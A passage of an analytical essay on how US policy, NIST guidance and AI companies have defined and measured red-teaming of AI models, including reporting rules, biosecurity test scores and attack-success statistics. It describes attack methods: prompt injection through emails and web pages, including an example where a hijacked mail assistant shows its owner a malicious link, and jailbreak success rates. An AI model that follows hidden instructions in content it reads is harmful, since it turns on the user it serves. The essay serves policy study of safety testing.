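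That is a good argument for the first survey, but a weaker one for the permanent rule that Commerce proposed eight months later, which still did not require testing. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* argued that only mandatory safety measures or clearer liability would change companies' incentives. A less demanding remedy was to keep a pure reporting system but make each company state, for every area, whether it had tested and how much effort it had spent. Company B would then have had to report no testing in three areas and 50 questions in one.

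### The rule proposed in September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the January exercise a "pilot survey". Its proposed rule would have turned the survey into a regular procedure:

1. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau by email if it planned, within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a computing cluster above a set size.
2. The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
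3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

Companies that failed to comply could face civil and criminal penalties, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The rule would also have let the bureau choose what to ask, whereas under a voluntary commitment each company decides what to share.

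The proposal was vaguer about red-teaming than the order. The bureau's questions had to cover a model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing", but the clause no longer mentioned NIST's guidance or the four areas. The areas appeared only in the explanation before the rule. The proposal repeated the order's definition of red-teaming almost word for word and didn't define "relevant".

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) asked the Bureau to reverse both omissions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted the clause to refer to NIST's guidance for dual-use models, which was still a draft. It also wanted the four areas restored, but only for tests that a company had conducted, so its version would not have required testing either.

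METR also proposed replacing "performance" with "safety" in the clause covering steps to "improve performance on these red-team tests", a phrase taken from the order. The original wording makes sense for a safeguard test, where a good score means the model kept refusing harmful requests. But if a capability evaluation measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model, which is the opposite of what the government wanted.

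METR also listed tests that the bureau could ask about, including a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and success rates for jailbreaks. It suggested studies that compare how people perform with and without a model's help, and wanted companies to report how much time the participants had, how experienced they were, and whether the model had been trained not to refuse harmful requests. Results from a public set of challenges are easier to compare across companies than results from studies that each company designs itself.

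*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, focused on how companies should describe whatever tests they ran. It proposed that each report include the method, setting, raw data, outliers and an anonymous profile of every tester, with their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. Chaudhry wanted raw data because companies usually report averages. A defence official needs to know if a model gives a usable answer about a biological weapon even once in 1,000 attempts, but the median result would be a failure and the average success rate would be 0.1%.

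Other groups wanted sources of information besides the company's own report. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC proposed AI reporting* suggested a protected channel for employees and quarterly interviews with staff. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel for employees and third parties. MIRI asked for prompt notice of unplanned training runs, partly to stop companies from gaining time by starting a risky run just after filing a quarterly report.

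Business groups mostly wanted fewer reports. The bureau had estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) divided this by 15 companies, got 333 hours each, and called that the maximum the bureau expected. It is actually the minimum average, because the same total split among five companies comes to 1,000 hours each. The Chamber inferred a higher workload from its members' experience, but thought that even this justified only annual reports. It also complained that the proposal wasn't specific enough for companies to carry out. SIIA would have accepted reports once or twice a year. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, asked for adjusted requirements for open-source models.

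SIIA and the safety groups agreed that the questions about dangerous capabilities needed work. SIIA cited the "early state of the science" and wanted the bureau to refine its questions over time, so that they named the right unwanted behaviours and were based on threat models. Chaudhry's approach could start at once, because a company can describe who tested its model, how, and with what result even if nobody has agreed on the right test. Such reports would also have helped the people writing the guidelines, and MIRI recommended sharing evaluation results with NIST's AI Safety Institute.

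Comments closed on 11 October 2024. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The Institute for Law & AI expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration changed policy.

### Testing rules for federal agencies

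The order also led to a duty to test, but it applied to the government's own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10, which covered AI that affects people's safety or rights, such as software that helps decide who receives a government benefit. By 1 December 2024 agencies had to test such systems in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation from an office not directly involved in developing them, and monitor them in use. An agency that couldn't meet the requirements had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

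The memo therefore settled who checks the work and what follows from a failure, two points that the order had left open for companies. But it required a different kind of test. An agency had to show that a system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks, which it could do without anyone attacking the system. Red-teaming came up mainly in the memo's advice on buying generative AI, where the budget office encouraged agencies to require suppliers to hand over the results of their testing, including red-teaming. This recommendation left the method to the supplier and the agency.

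### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Commerce had not finalized the reporting rule by then. The budget office replaced M-24-10 that April.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect red-team results, but Commerce could still have surveyed AI companies again, because the power to collect the results came from the Defense Production Act and an older executive order, which both remained in force. NIST's guidance for dual-use models was still a draft when the 2023 order ended. If a draft doesn't count as guidance, the stopgap applied from the first survey until the order ended, and no company ever had to report a test "based on" NIST's guidelines.

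## Writing the guidelines afterwards: NIST from 2024 to 2026

NIST writes its guidance by consultation. At a workshop in February 2024, Elham Tabassi, one of its senior AI officials, said that NIST holds listening sessions, distils what it hears, develops measurement standards and then helps people use them. The executive order allowed 270 days for all of this. When NIST published its request for public comments on 21 December 2023, 218 days remained before the deadline.

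### What respondents asked for

The request covered red-teaming, watermarking AI-generated content, and AI standards. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University analysed the replies. They describe the main themes but don't count how many respondents held each view. Their breakdown by type of respondent needs some care because it lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, as a government agency.

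Companies and civil society groups agreed that the order's definition of red-teaming was too vague, and even companies that already red-teamed their models wanted concrete guidance. Google complained that people often used the term "as a catch-all" for safety testing, which it called confusing and potentially counterproductive. Respondents disagreed about what should replace the definition.

One disagreement was about scope. Google, Meta and the RAND Corporation wanted NIST to borrow from cybersecurity. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, offered a definition further from that tradition, in which red-teaming prompts look like ordinary language, unlike the engineered inputs that researchers use to fool machine-learning systems. OpenAI, Mozilla and the Consumer Technology Association asked NIST to distinguish between red-teaming a model and red-teaming the system around it. OpenAI said it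 repeated its tests of ChatGPT when it changed the product's interface, even if the model stayed the same. Many individuals wrote about the use of artists' work as training data without their consent, a problem that red-teaming could not fix.

The same uncertainty came up at the February workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), panellists asked whether red-teaming had to be adversarial or could simply mean looking for flaws. They tended to favour testing whole systems as well as models, and one wanted legislation to standardise red-teaming.

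Respondents also disagreed about who should do the testing. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but didn't explain how to judge feasibility. To control costs, Intel suggested starting with AI engineers and professional red-teamers and adding experts in other fields as needed. Mozilla wanted independent testing and tools to help outsiders do it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted teams that combined experienced jailbreakers with subject experts and represented the system's expected users. IAPS (2024), a think tank, asked NIST to recommend that developers give outsiders adequate access to their models.

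Feffer and colleagues read the companies' answers as an attempt to deflect responsibility. That may be unfair to Intel, because specialists are expensive and not every model needs testing by a chemist. The criticism fits Google's condition better, because it would leave the decision about outside testing to the company being tested unless someone else defined "feasible".

Google proposed a disclosure rule from software security. A company would have to publish a vulnerability only if users needed to act, for example by installing an update, or if someone had maliciously exploited it and affected users or customers. Google also wanted time to fix a flaw before reporting it. This works reasonably well for software that a company can patch, but many flaws in language models have no known fix. If a red team found that a model gives novices useful help with a weapon, users would have no update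 to install and there might be no known attack, so the company could keep the finding from the public indefinitely. Google's rule would treat withholding the details of such a finding the same as withholding the fact that the danger exists.

### Six exercises, 104 papers and the charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues had already examined what people were calling red-teaming. Their study, which appeared in January 2024 and which they later revised, covers six exercises: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of two generations of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON.

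The exercises had little in common. Crowdworkers and convention visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Some organisations ran a single round, and others used early findings to decide what to test next. The organisers published specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. None disclosed the full cost, and no reporting standard required them to. Companies often didn't explain how they had fixed the problems they found, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the fixes worked.

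Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest one possible reason. Conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team may recommend it but has no power to block it. However, their sample probably misses cases in which red-teaming did stop a release. They found their cases by searching for public reports and news stories, and a company that shelves a model after a bad test has little reason to publish a report about it.

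They also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks and sorted them by the kind of risk each one studied. People disagree about the definition and seriousness of "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, but agree that "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, are unacceptable in any context.

| Kind of harm studied | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dissentive: people disagree about it | 69 |
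| Consentive: people agree about it | 19 |
| Both | 14 |
| Neither | 2 |

Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers have spent too much effort on behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts, which they call dissentive. The imbalance is large, but it depends on where they drew the line. They count material for phishing, emails that trick people into giving up passwords, as unacceptable in any situation, although security staff write such emails to train their colleagues. They count questions about how to build a bomb as dissentive, partly because the information is easy to find elsewhere. Another team could classify several papers differently. They acknowledge that the two categories are ends of a spectrum.

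The papers also differed in what the attacker could do. In some, the attacker could only type prompts. In others, the attacker could tamper with the training data or run copies of a model with and without safety training. A model that withstands an attacker limited to prompts may fail against the others.

*Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* draws on this evidence to argue that red-teaming, as public sources define it, is security theatre when used as an answer to every concern about a model's safety. Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues consider the tests necessary and accept that companies may do effective work behind closed doors. Their evidence supports the claim that nobody outside a company could tell from the public record whether an exercise was thorough or token. It doesn't show that the exercises were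 useless, since all six found problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

As a remedy, they proposed a set of questions for before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, for example, the organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, which weakness they are looking for and how much risk they would accept. During the exercise, they should ask whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker. Afterwards, they should say who will fix the problems and how to check the fixes. Every report should state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met the goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the model underwent.

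Feffer and colleagues call the questions a starting point, not finished guidelines, and have no evidence yet that teams who use them find more problems. They also relied only on public sources, and most of the papers they reviewed were written before the executive order or within a few months of it. The study therefore describes the practices that NIST had to turn into a method, but can't show how developers responded to the order. Hoda Heidari, one of the researchers, presented a version of the questions at the workshop where Tabassi spoke, so NIST had heard them five months before its deadline.

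### The generative AI profile of July 2024

NIST published several documents on 26 July 2024, the 270th day. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) lists final reports on generative AI, secure software and international standards, and a first draft on the misuse of powerful models. It also lists Dioptra, a free software package that measures how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

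NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) applies the agency's general advice on AI risk to systems that generate text, images and other content. It lists more than 200 suggested actions for 12 kinds of risk. NIST wrote it under a clause of the order that asked for a companion to its existing risk framework, not under the neighbouring clause on red-teaming guidelines. It was still the only final NIST document from that summer with a general account of AI red-teaming.

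That account takes up less than a page and a half of an appendix. NIST calls red-teaming "an evolving practice" and defines it as a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws "such as inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". This settles the dispute about scope in favour of the broadest reading. The order's list of flaws didn't mention inaccuracy, but under NIST's definition a red team can report a chatbot's wrong date as a flaw. NIST also classes red-teaming as a form of "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups and field tests.

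On the choice of testers, the profile describes four options:

- members of the public, who are more effective in large groups
- experts in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity
- a combination, in which experts might check or rewrite prompts from the public
- people working with an AI system, which can cost less than people alone

NIST advises that a team should have varied backgrounds and expertise in the relevant field, and that someone should analyse its findings further before the organisation acts on them. But it gives no rule for choosing among the four options beyond "the use case", even though they would produce very different tests. For example, a company worried about biological weapons could satisfy this passage by using a group of volunteers.

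In the same appendix, NIST warned that existing pre-release tests "may be inadequate", that developers may apply them unsystematically, and that jailbreak tests may not systematically show whether a system is valid or reliable. Elsewhere in the profile it blamed the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety". Given these doubts, NIST could hardly have prescribed one test in the same document. It could still have prescribed what developers must record about whichever test they chose, because that does not require agreement on the right test.

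### The drafts on misuse

The other document of that summer, AI 800-1, was closer to what the order had asked for. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, wrote it to address people who misuse powerful models to cause harm. The first draft set out seven objectives, from anticipating misuse to being open about how a developer manages it, and NIST took comments until 9 September 2024.

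The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), appeared in January 2025. It keeps seven objectives in much the same order and quotes the order's clause on red-teaming guidelines as part of its legal basis. Under the fourth objective, measuring risk, it separates capability evaluation with full elicitation (Practice 4.1) from safeguard testing (Practice 4.2, "Red-team safeguards").

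This separation is useful because the order had grouped both kinds of test together. The draft also gave "red-teaming" a much narrower meaning than AI 600-1 had given it six months earlier. If the draft had become final while the order was in force, a company could have argued that the requirement to report red-team results "based on" NIST's guidance covered its safeguard tests but not its capability evaluations. The reply would have been that the order itself defined red-teaming broadly.

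Practice 4.2 has nine recommendations. Together with the rest of the draft, they touch on all seven points that a test requirement has to settle.

| Point | AI 600-1, passage on red-teaming | AI 800-1, second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Model or system, before release | Consider testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a product |
| Threat model | Nothing specific | List each attacker, the steps to the harm, and where the model helps |
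| Testers | Public, experts, a mix, or people with AI | Chosen for ability to succeed, expertise, independence and lack of conflicting incentives |
| Access | Nothing specific | At least as much information as an attacker would have; consider every level up to the weights |
| Effort | Nothing specific | Match the attacker's time and resources, or compensate for the gap |
| Measure of success | Nothing specific | A clear task and a performance metric, which the developer chooses |
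| What follows from a failure | Further analysis before decisions | Steps planned in advance; no failure rate that blocks release |

The recommendation on effort addresses the gap between a red team's resources and an attacker's, which most published exercises ignored. Suppose each hour of skilled work has a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard, independently of the other hours. A red team that works for 40 hours has about a 4% chance of succeeding, so it will probably report that the safeguard held, even though an attacker who works for 2,000 hours has about an 86% chance of getting past it. The draft therefore advises developers to compare the team's time and expertise with the attacker's and to make up for any gap, for example by giving the team more access or dividing a hard task into easier parts. It doesn't specify how much extra access would make up for a difference of 1,960 hours,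 which probably nobody knew at the time.

Another recommendation covers tests in which the real harm is too dangerous to attempt. A red team can't build a weapon to find out whether a model helps, so it works on a harmless substitute. The draft recommends a substitute at least as easy as the real task, counting any difficulty that the safeguards add. If a capable team fails at such a substitute, it would probably have failed at the real task too, whereas failure at a harder substitute would give no such reassurance. Success at the easier task proves much less, because the real task may still be too hard.

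The draft also lists what a developer should record about each exercise: the risk it addressed, its goal, the team's members and expertise, and the resources, access and time they had. The record should include a summary of the results and the team's interpretation of them. Feffer and colleagues wanted many of the same details in every report. Such details would let a reader distinguish an exercise that took an afternoon from one that took a month. A developer could keep the full record private, or share sensitive parts only with national security authorities.

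AI 600-1 is a list of considerations. Practice 4.2 is better, and resembles the planning stage of a cybersecurity exercise, including the advice to waive legal terms that might deter testers. But it is still not a procedure that would lead two competent teams to run the same test. One developer could choose "a complete and correct set of instructions, as judged by three biologists" as its metric and allow 500 hours. Another could count any answer to any of 50 forbidden questions and allow 20 hours. Both would have followed the draft, but their results couldn't be compared.

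The Safety Institute left this latitude on purpose. It described its practices as examples that might not suit every context, and warned that methods for judging whether safeguards work "are nascent". This was defensible in January 2025, since a detailed test might have entrenched a bad method or gone out of date within months. But it also meant that a company could cite the guidance in support of almost any serious exercise, and a regulator could not have used it to fail one.

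### Did NIST ever finish AI 800-1?

NIST apparently did not finalize the second draft. President Trump revoked the order the same month the draft appeared. The news list of the institute's successor, which runs to late November 2026, includes the second draft but no final version. Executive Gov, a trade publication, also reported that NIST planned to use "Draft NIST AI 800-1" in later work on AI security.

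The revocation doesn't fully explain this, because the second draft also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which the president can't revoke, so NIST still had a legal basis for finishing it. But the institute's purpose had changed. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept testing models, including several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and worked with American developers under agreements. It also kept the AI 800 series, but used the next three numbers for narrower subjects.

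AI 800-2, whose first draft was open for comments until 31 March 2026, deals with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can run and score without a person. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and analysing the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Benchmarks are easier to standardise than red-teaming because everyone can run the same questions, but a fixed list can't adapt to a model's answers as an attacker does. Executive Gov reported that NIST cautioned that benchmarks don't suit every evaluation.

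AI 800-3 covers the statistics of such tests. According to Executive Gov, it distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, a model's score on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, its expected score on a larger population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 70 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, with no uncertainty. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger population, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points, so its generalised accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. NIST recommends considering a family of regression models that can measure this uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator specifies them correctly.

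Red-team results need the same care, since a low failure rate on 100 forbidden requests is weak evidence about the requests nobody tried. Attackers add a complication because they look for the worst question in a population, while generalised accuracy describes the average one.

NIST's AI 800-4, from March 2026, describes current practices and problems in monitoring deployed AI, based on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research. Monitoring can catch attacks that a red team missed before release, but it can't replace red-teaming because it starts only once the model is available to attackers.

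A separate NIST draft, AI 200-2, leaves the tester the most choice of method. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage process for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of "relying on one-size-fits-all tests". This suits a hospital and a bank that use AI for different purposes, but it is less useful to an official who wants to compare two general-purpose models for the same danger.

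### Testing agents

By 2026 NIST also had to consider agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. That month, in slides for an American National Standards Institute summit, Schlenoff outlined NIST's priorities and wrote that "No consensus standards yet exist for agents".

Agents make it easier to decide what counts as a failure in red-teaming. If an attacker tricks an agent into sending a private file to a stranger, the agent has clearly failed. Other parts of red-teaming get harder, because the attacker no longer has to be the person typing and can hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads.

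On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems that concentrates on agents. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to limit the damage. Testers who used it could at least state their threat models in the same terms, which the 104 papers had not done. But the taxonomy doesn't specify which attacks a developer should try, for how long, or how many successful attacks are acceptable. NIST presents it as a common language to inform "future practice guides".

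### What is still undone from the 2023 assignment

Since the revocation, NIST no longer owes anyone the work that the order's clause on red-teaming assigned to it. Measured against that clause, the work stands as follows:

- **Red-teaming procedures.** NIST has published no final document that takes a developer through a red-team test from the threat model to the decision that follows. The nearest thing is Practice 4.2.
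- **Guidance on dual-use models.** AI 800-1 went through two drafts and apparently stopped.
- **Testing environments.** NIST delivered Dioptra, but a tool that measures how attacks degrade a system's performance answers only part of the question. A model can perform perfectly while it helps someone plan an attack.

No NIST document in the series sets a failure rate above which a developer should hold back a model. The order didn't explicitly ask for one, and how much risk to tolerate is arguably a political decision that a measurement agency should not make alone. Until someone makes that decision, nobody can say whether a model has passed or failed a red-team test, however accurate the measurement.

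NIST's most recent step towards a shared method is a draft on measuring uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November 2026, announces the draft. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for AI.) Uplift studies address the main fear behind the order, that a model might help a novice build a weapon. Comments close on 22 February 2027, more than three years after the order set NIST a 270-day deadline.

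## How AI companies defined the test for themselves

AI companies had models to release and couldn't wait for NIST, so they worked out their own versions of the test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quoted the executive order's definition of red-teaming and noted that NIST's guidelines would draw partly on methods that companies like OpenAI had developed. The order therefore directed companies to NIST for a method that depended partly on the companies' own work.

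### Five working definitions

The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, from October 2023, defines red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to find harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or "infrastructural threats". The Forum illustrated this with one exercise from each of its four founding members, and the exercises had little in common:

- At Microsoft, more than 20 specialists explored GPT-4 without any of Microsoft's own safeguards. More than 50 then attacked Bing Chat, the company's first product built on the model, in weekly rounds with safeguards on. They still found new risks.
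- OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 as it added safeguards. The Forum counts 41 experts, while OpenAI's own report says more than 50.
- DeepMind used one language model to attack another. The Forum writes that about 500,000 questions "elicited offensive responses", which confuses attempts with successes, since only 3.7% of the questions in DeepMind's first run did so.
- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. It taught them to jailbreak its model and switched off the monitoring that it uses on the public version.

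OpenAI and Microsoft later described their general methods at greater length. The table compares those accounts with the Forum's definition and with the exercises at Anthropic and DeepMind. Those exercises were single projects and don't represent everything the two companies do. "Open" means that each team decides for itself.

| Point | Forum, 2023 | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2023 | DeepMind, 2022 | Microsoft, 2025 |
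|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The full system, including data and infrastructure | Whichever version suits the goal | A model with refusals but no monitoring | A chatbot built on the Gopher model | A model or a finished application |
| Threat model | Open | Ideally one for each area | Someone seeking to do harm with biology | Open | A named actor, hostile or innocent |
| Testers | Open | Outside experts chosen by OpenAI | Biosecurity experts | Another language model | Microsoft's own red team |
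| Access | Open | Four levels, from unguarded model to released product | A special interface and lessons in jailbreaking | The chatbot's replies | Open |
| Effort | Open | Open | More than 150 hours | About 500,000 questions | Open |
| Measure of success | Open | Testers' ratings of risk | Tasks chosen with experts | An automated score | Harmful impact, with no set rate |
| What follows from a failure | Safeguards, then new tests | Safeguards and automated tests | Safeguards and repeatable tests | Open | Product teams make the fixes |

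Only Anthropic's column has a definite entry in every row, because it describes one exercise in one field. None of the five sets a failure rate at which a company should hold back a model.

The companies also disagree about whether red-teaming needs an adversary. Microsoft's team describes each attack by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In an example from *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a scammer hides instructions in an email to someone whose AI assistant summarises their mail. The assistant can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from the text of an email, so it shows the owner a malicious link. But the actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. If a chatbot gives a worried parent bad medical advice, Microsoft's team could record that as a red-team finding, but it would fall outside Anthropic's biosecurity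 exercise.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that the usual corporate practice of testing a finished model is too narrow, because red-teaming was originally meant to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. Their red team would include managers and lawyers, and would start by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. This approach may well prevent more harm than another round of jailbreaks, but it would be an awkward basis for a mandate because officials can count attacks on a model more easily than assumptions questioned in a meeting.

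The Frontier Model Forum's later *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* treats red-teaming as a method, alongside benchmarks and controlled trials. It separates the method of a test from its purpose, which may be to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, check its safeguards, or measure uplift. Red-teaming can therefore serve as either a capability evaluation or a safeguard test. The taxonomy is clearer than the 2023 definition, but the Forum still used the executive order's wording to define red-teaming itself.

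The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledged that there was "little scientific consensus" on how to evaluate particular dangers. It warned that small changes in a prompt can change a score greatly. It recommended using several kinds of prompt for each task and testing both the model and the system around it.

### From red-teaming to safety frameworks

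The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 went further than the White House pledges on what companies should do with test results. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, its own rules on which severe risks it tests for and what results trigger which safeguards. The companies promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies chose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others where they thought it appropriate.

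OpenAI had already published its first framework in December 2023. Current frameworks work in four steps, which OpenAI's rules on biology illustrate.

1. The company names a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.
2. It sets a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.
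3. It tests the model. OpenAI uses harmless substitutes for making a weapon and gives each an "indicative" score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold.
4. It ties safeguards to the result. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even while only OpenAI's staff are using it.

This was a real improvement on the 2023 mandates, which left a company free to read its results and do nothing. But the thresholds are written in words, so somebody still has to decide which numerical test score amounts to "meaningful" help.

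OpenAI applied this procedure to cybersecurity in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted before it had proof and treated an inconclusive test as a reason for caution, which is the right approach to a severe risk.

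Four weeks later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the model had reached Critical, the company's highest level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had added monitoring and tighter security, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. This fits the framework, which requires OpenAI to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold but allows release if the company judges the safeguards good enough.

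### Testing for biological misuse

OpenAI assumes that the main obstacle for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon is practical laboratory skill, including what scientists learn by doing and rarely write down. It therefore tested Astra for the High level with four sets of questions about laboratory work. On three of them, the indicative threshold is the score of an expert who did better than about 80% of the experts tested. On the fourth, which covers unwritten knowledge, it is a consensus score among experts.

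| Test | Questions | Experts tested | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

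Astra exceeded two of the four thresholds on its raw scores, and three after OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The third was for the test of unwritten knowledge, where the adjustment added the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60. OpenAI made the adjustment because it had trained Astra to refuse some questions of this kind. This was the cautious choice, and OpenAI treated Astra as High. A company that published only the raw scores could report that the same model exceeded half the thresholds.

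The thresholds also match the definition of High only loosely, because OpenAI wants to know whether the model helps novices but compares it with experts. Astra scored 45.4% on published protocols, below the threshold of 54%, but a model that finds nearly half the errors in an experiment could greatly help someone who would find none. OpenAI acknowledges that studies of people working in laboratories might change its conclusion.

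For the Critical level, OpenAI asks whether a model can help design something new. With Astra, it retired two of its three tests for this and added three new ones. In the test it kept, the model studies 5,000 variants of a virus's shell, then predicts how efficiently 1,100 others will package genetic material. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. A simple baseline scores 0.288, and OpenAI provisionally set the threshold at 0.600. Astra didn't reach the Critical threshold on any of the four tests. Where OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse such work, it tested a version without that training, so the testers' access varied even within one system card.

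Anthropic's 2023 exercise had much the same purpose as OpenAI's High tests, which was to find out whether a model could help someone do harm with biology. The two used different methods, and the models are three years apart, so their results would differ even if the methods were the same.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 (High level) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Biosecurity experts questioning the model | Fixed sets of questions, with experts providing the comparison scores |
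| Effort | More than 150 hours | 646 questions |
| Access | Model that refuses, with experts taught to get past the refusals | Model that refuses, with refusals counted as correct |
| Measure | Experts' judgement of whether the information is precise and reliable | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Threshold | None stated | Mostly the 80th percentile of experts |
| Result | Expert-level information at times, rarely in most areas | Above three thresholds out of four |

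Nobody can convert one result into the other, so an official who had both couldn't tell whether Anthropic's model would have scored above 31% in virology, or whether Anthropic's experts would have found Astra's answers usable.

The two companies also name their tests differently. Anthropic called its exercise "frontier threats red teaming", while OpenAI says it runs its four sets of questions in addition to red-teaming. If a mandate covered only red-team results on biology, Anthropic would have to hand over its findings, but OpenAI could argue that the mandate didn't cover its four scores.

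### One model, several success rates

Safeguard tests usually produce a percentage, but these percentages are hard to compare when companies try each request a different number of times. Suppose three companies test the same model, which gives a forbidden answer 1% of the time whatever the request. One company tries each request once, another ten times and another a hundred times, and each counts a request as broken if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the expected share of broken requests after *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*, so the companies would report attack success rates of about 1%, 10% and 63%.

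OpenAI uses both ways of counting in the Astra card. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content the model reads, it reports the share of queries on which the model resisted the attack, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. For automated attackers that adapt over a conversation, it uses the stricter count, in which a model given *n* attacks succeeds only if it withstands all of them.

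The choice matters even for a score as high as 99.79%. A failure rate of 0.21% per query gives an attacker with 100 independent attempts about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. At the earlier rate of 3.77%, the chance was about 98%. The improvement is large, but an attacker who can automate attempts still has a good chance of succeeding.

A test with no successful attacks also can't rule out a low success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). After *n* failed attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 50 refusals in a row are compatible with a rate of about 6%. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

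All these figures assume that attempts are independent, and often they aren't:

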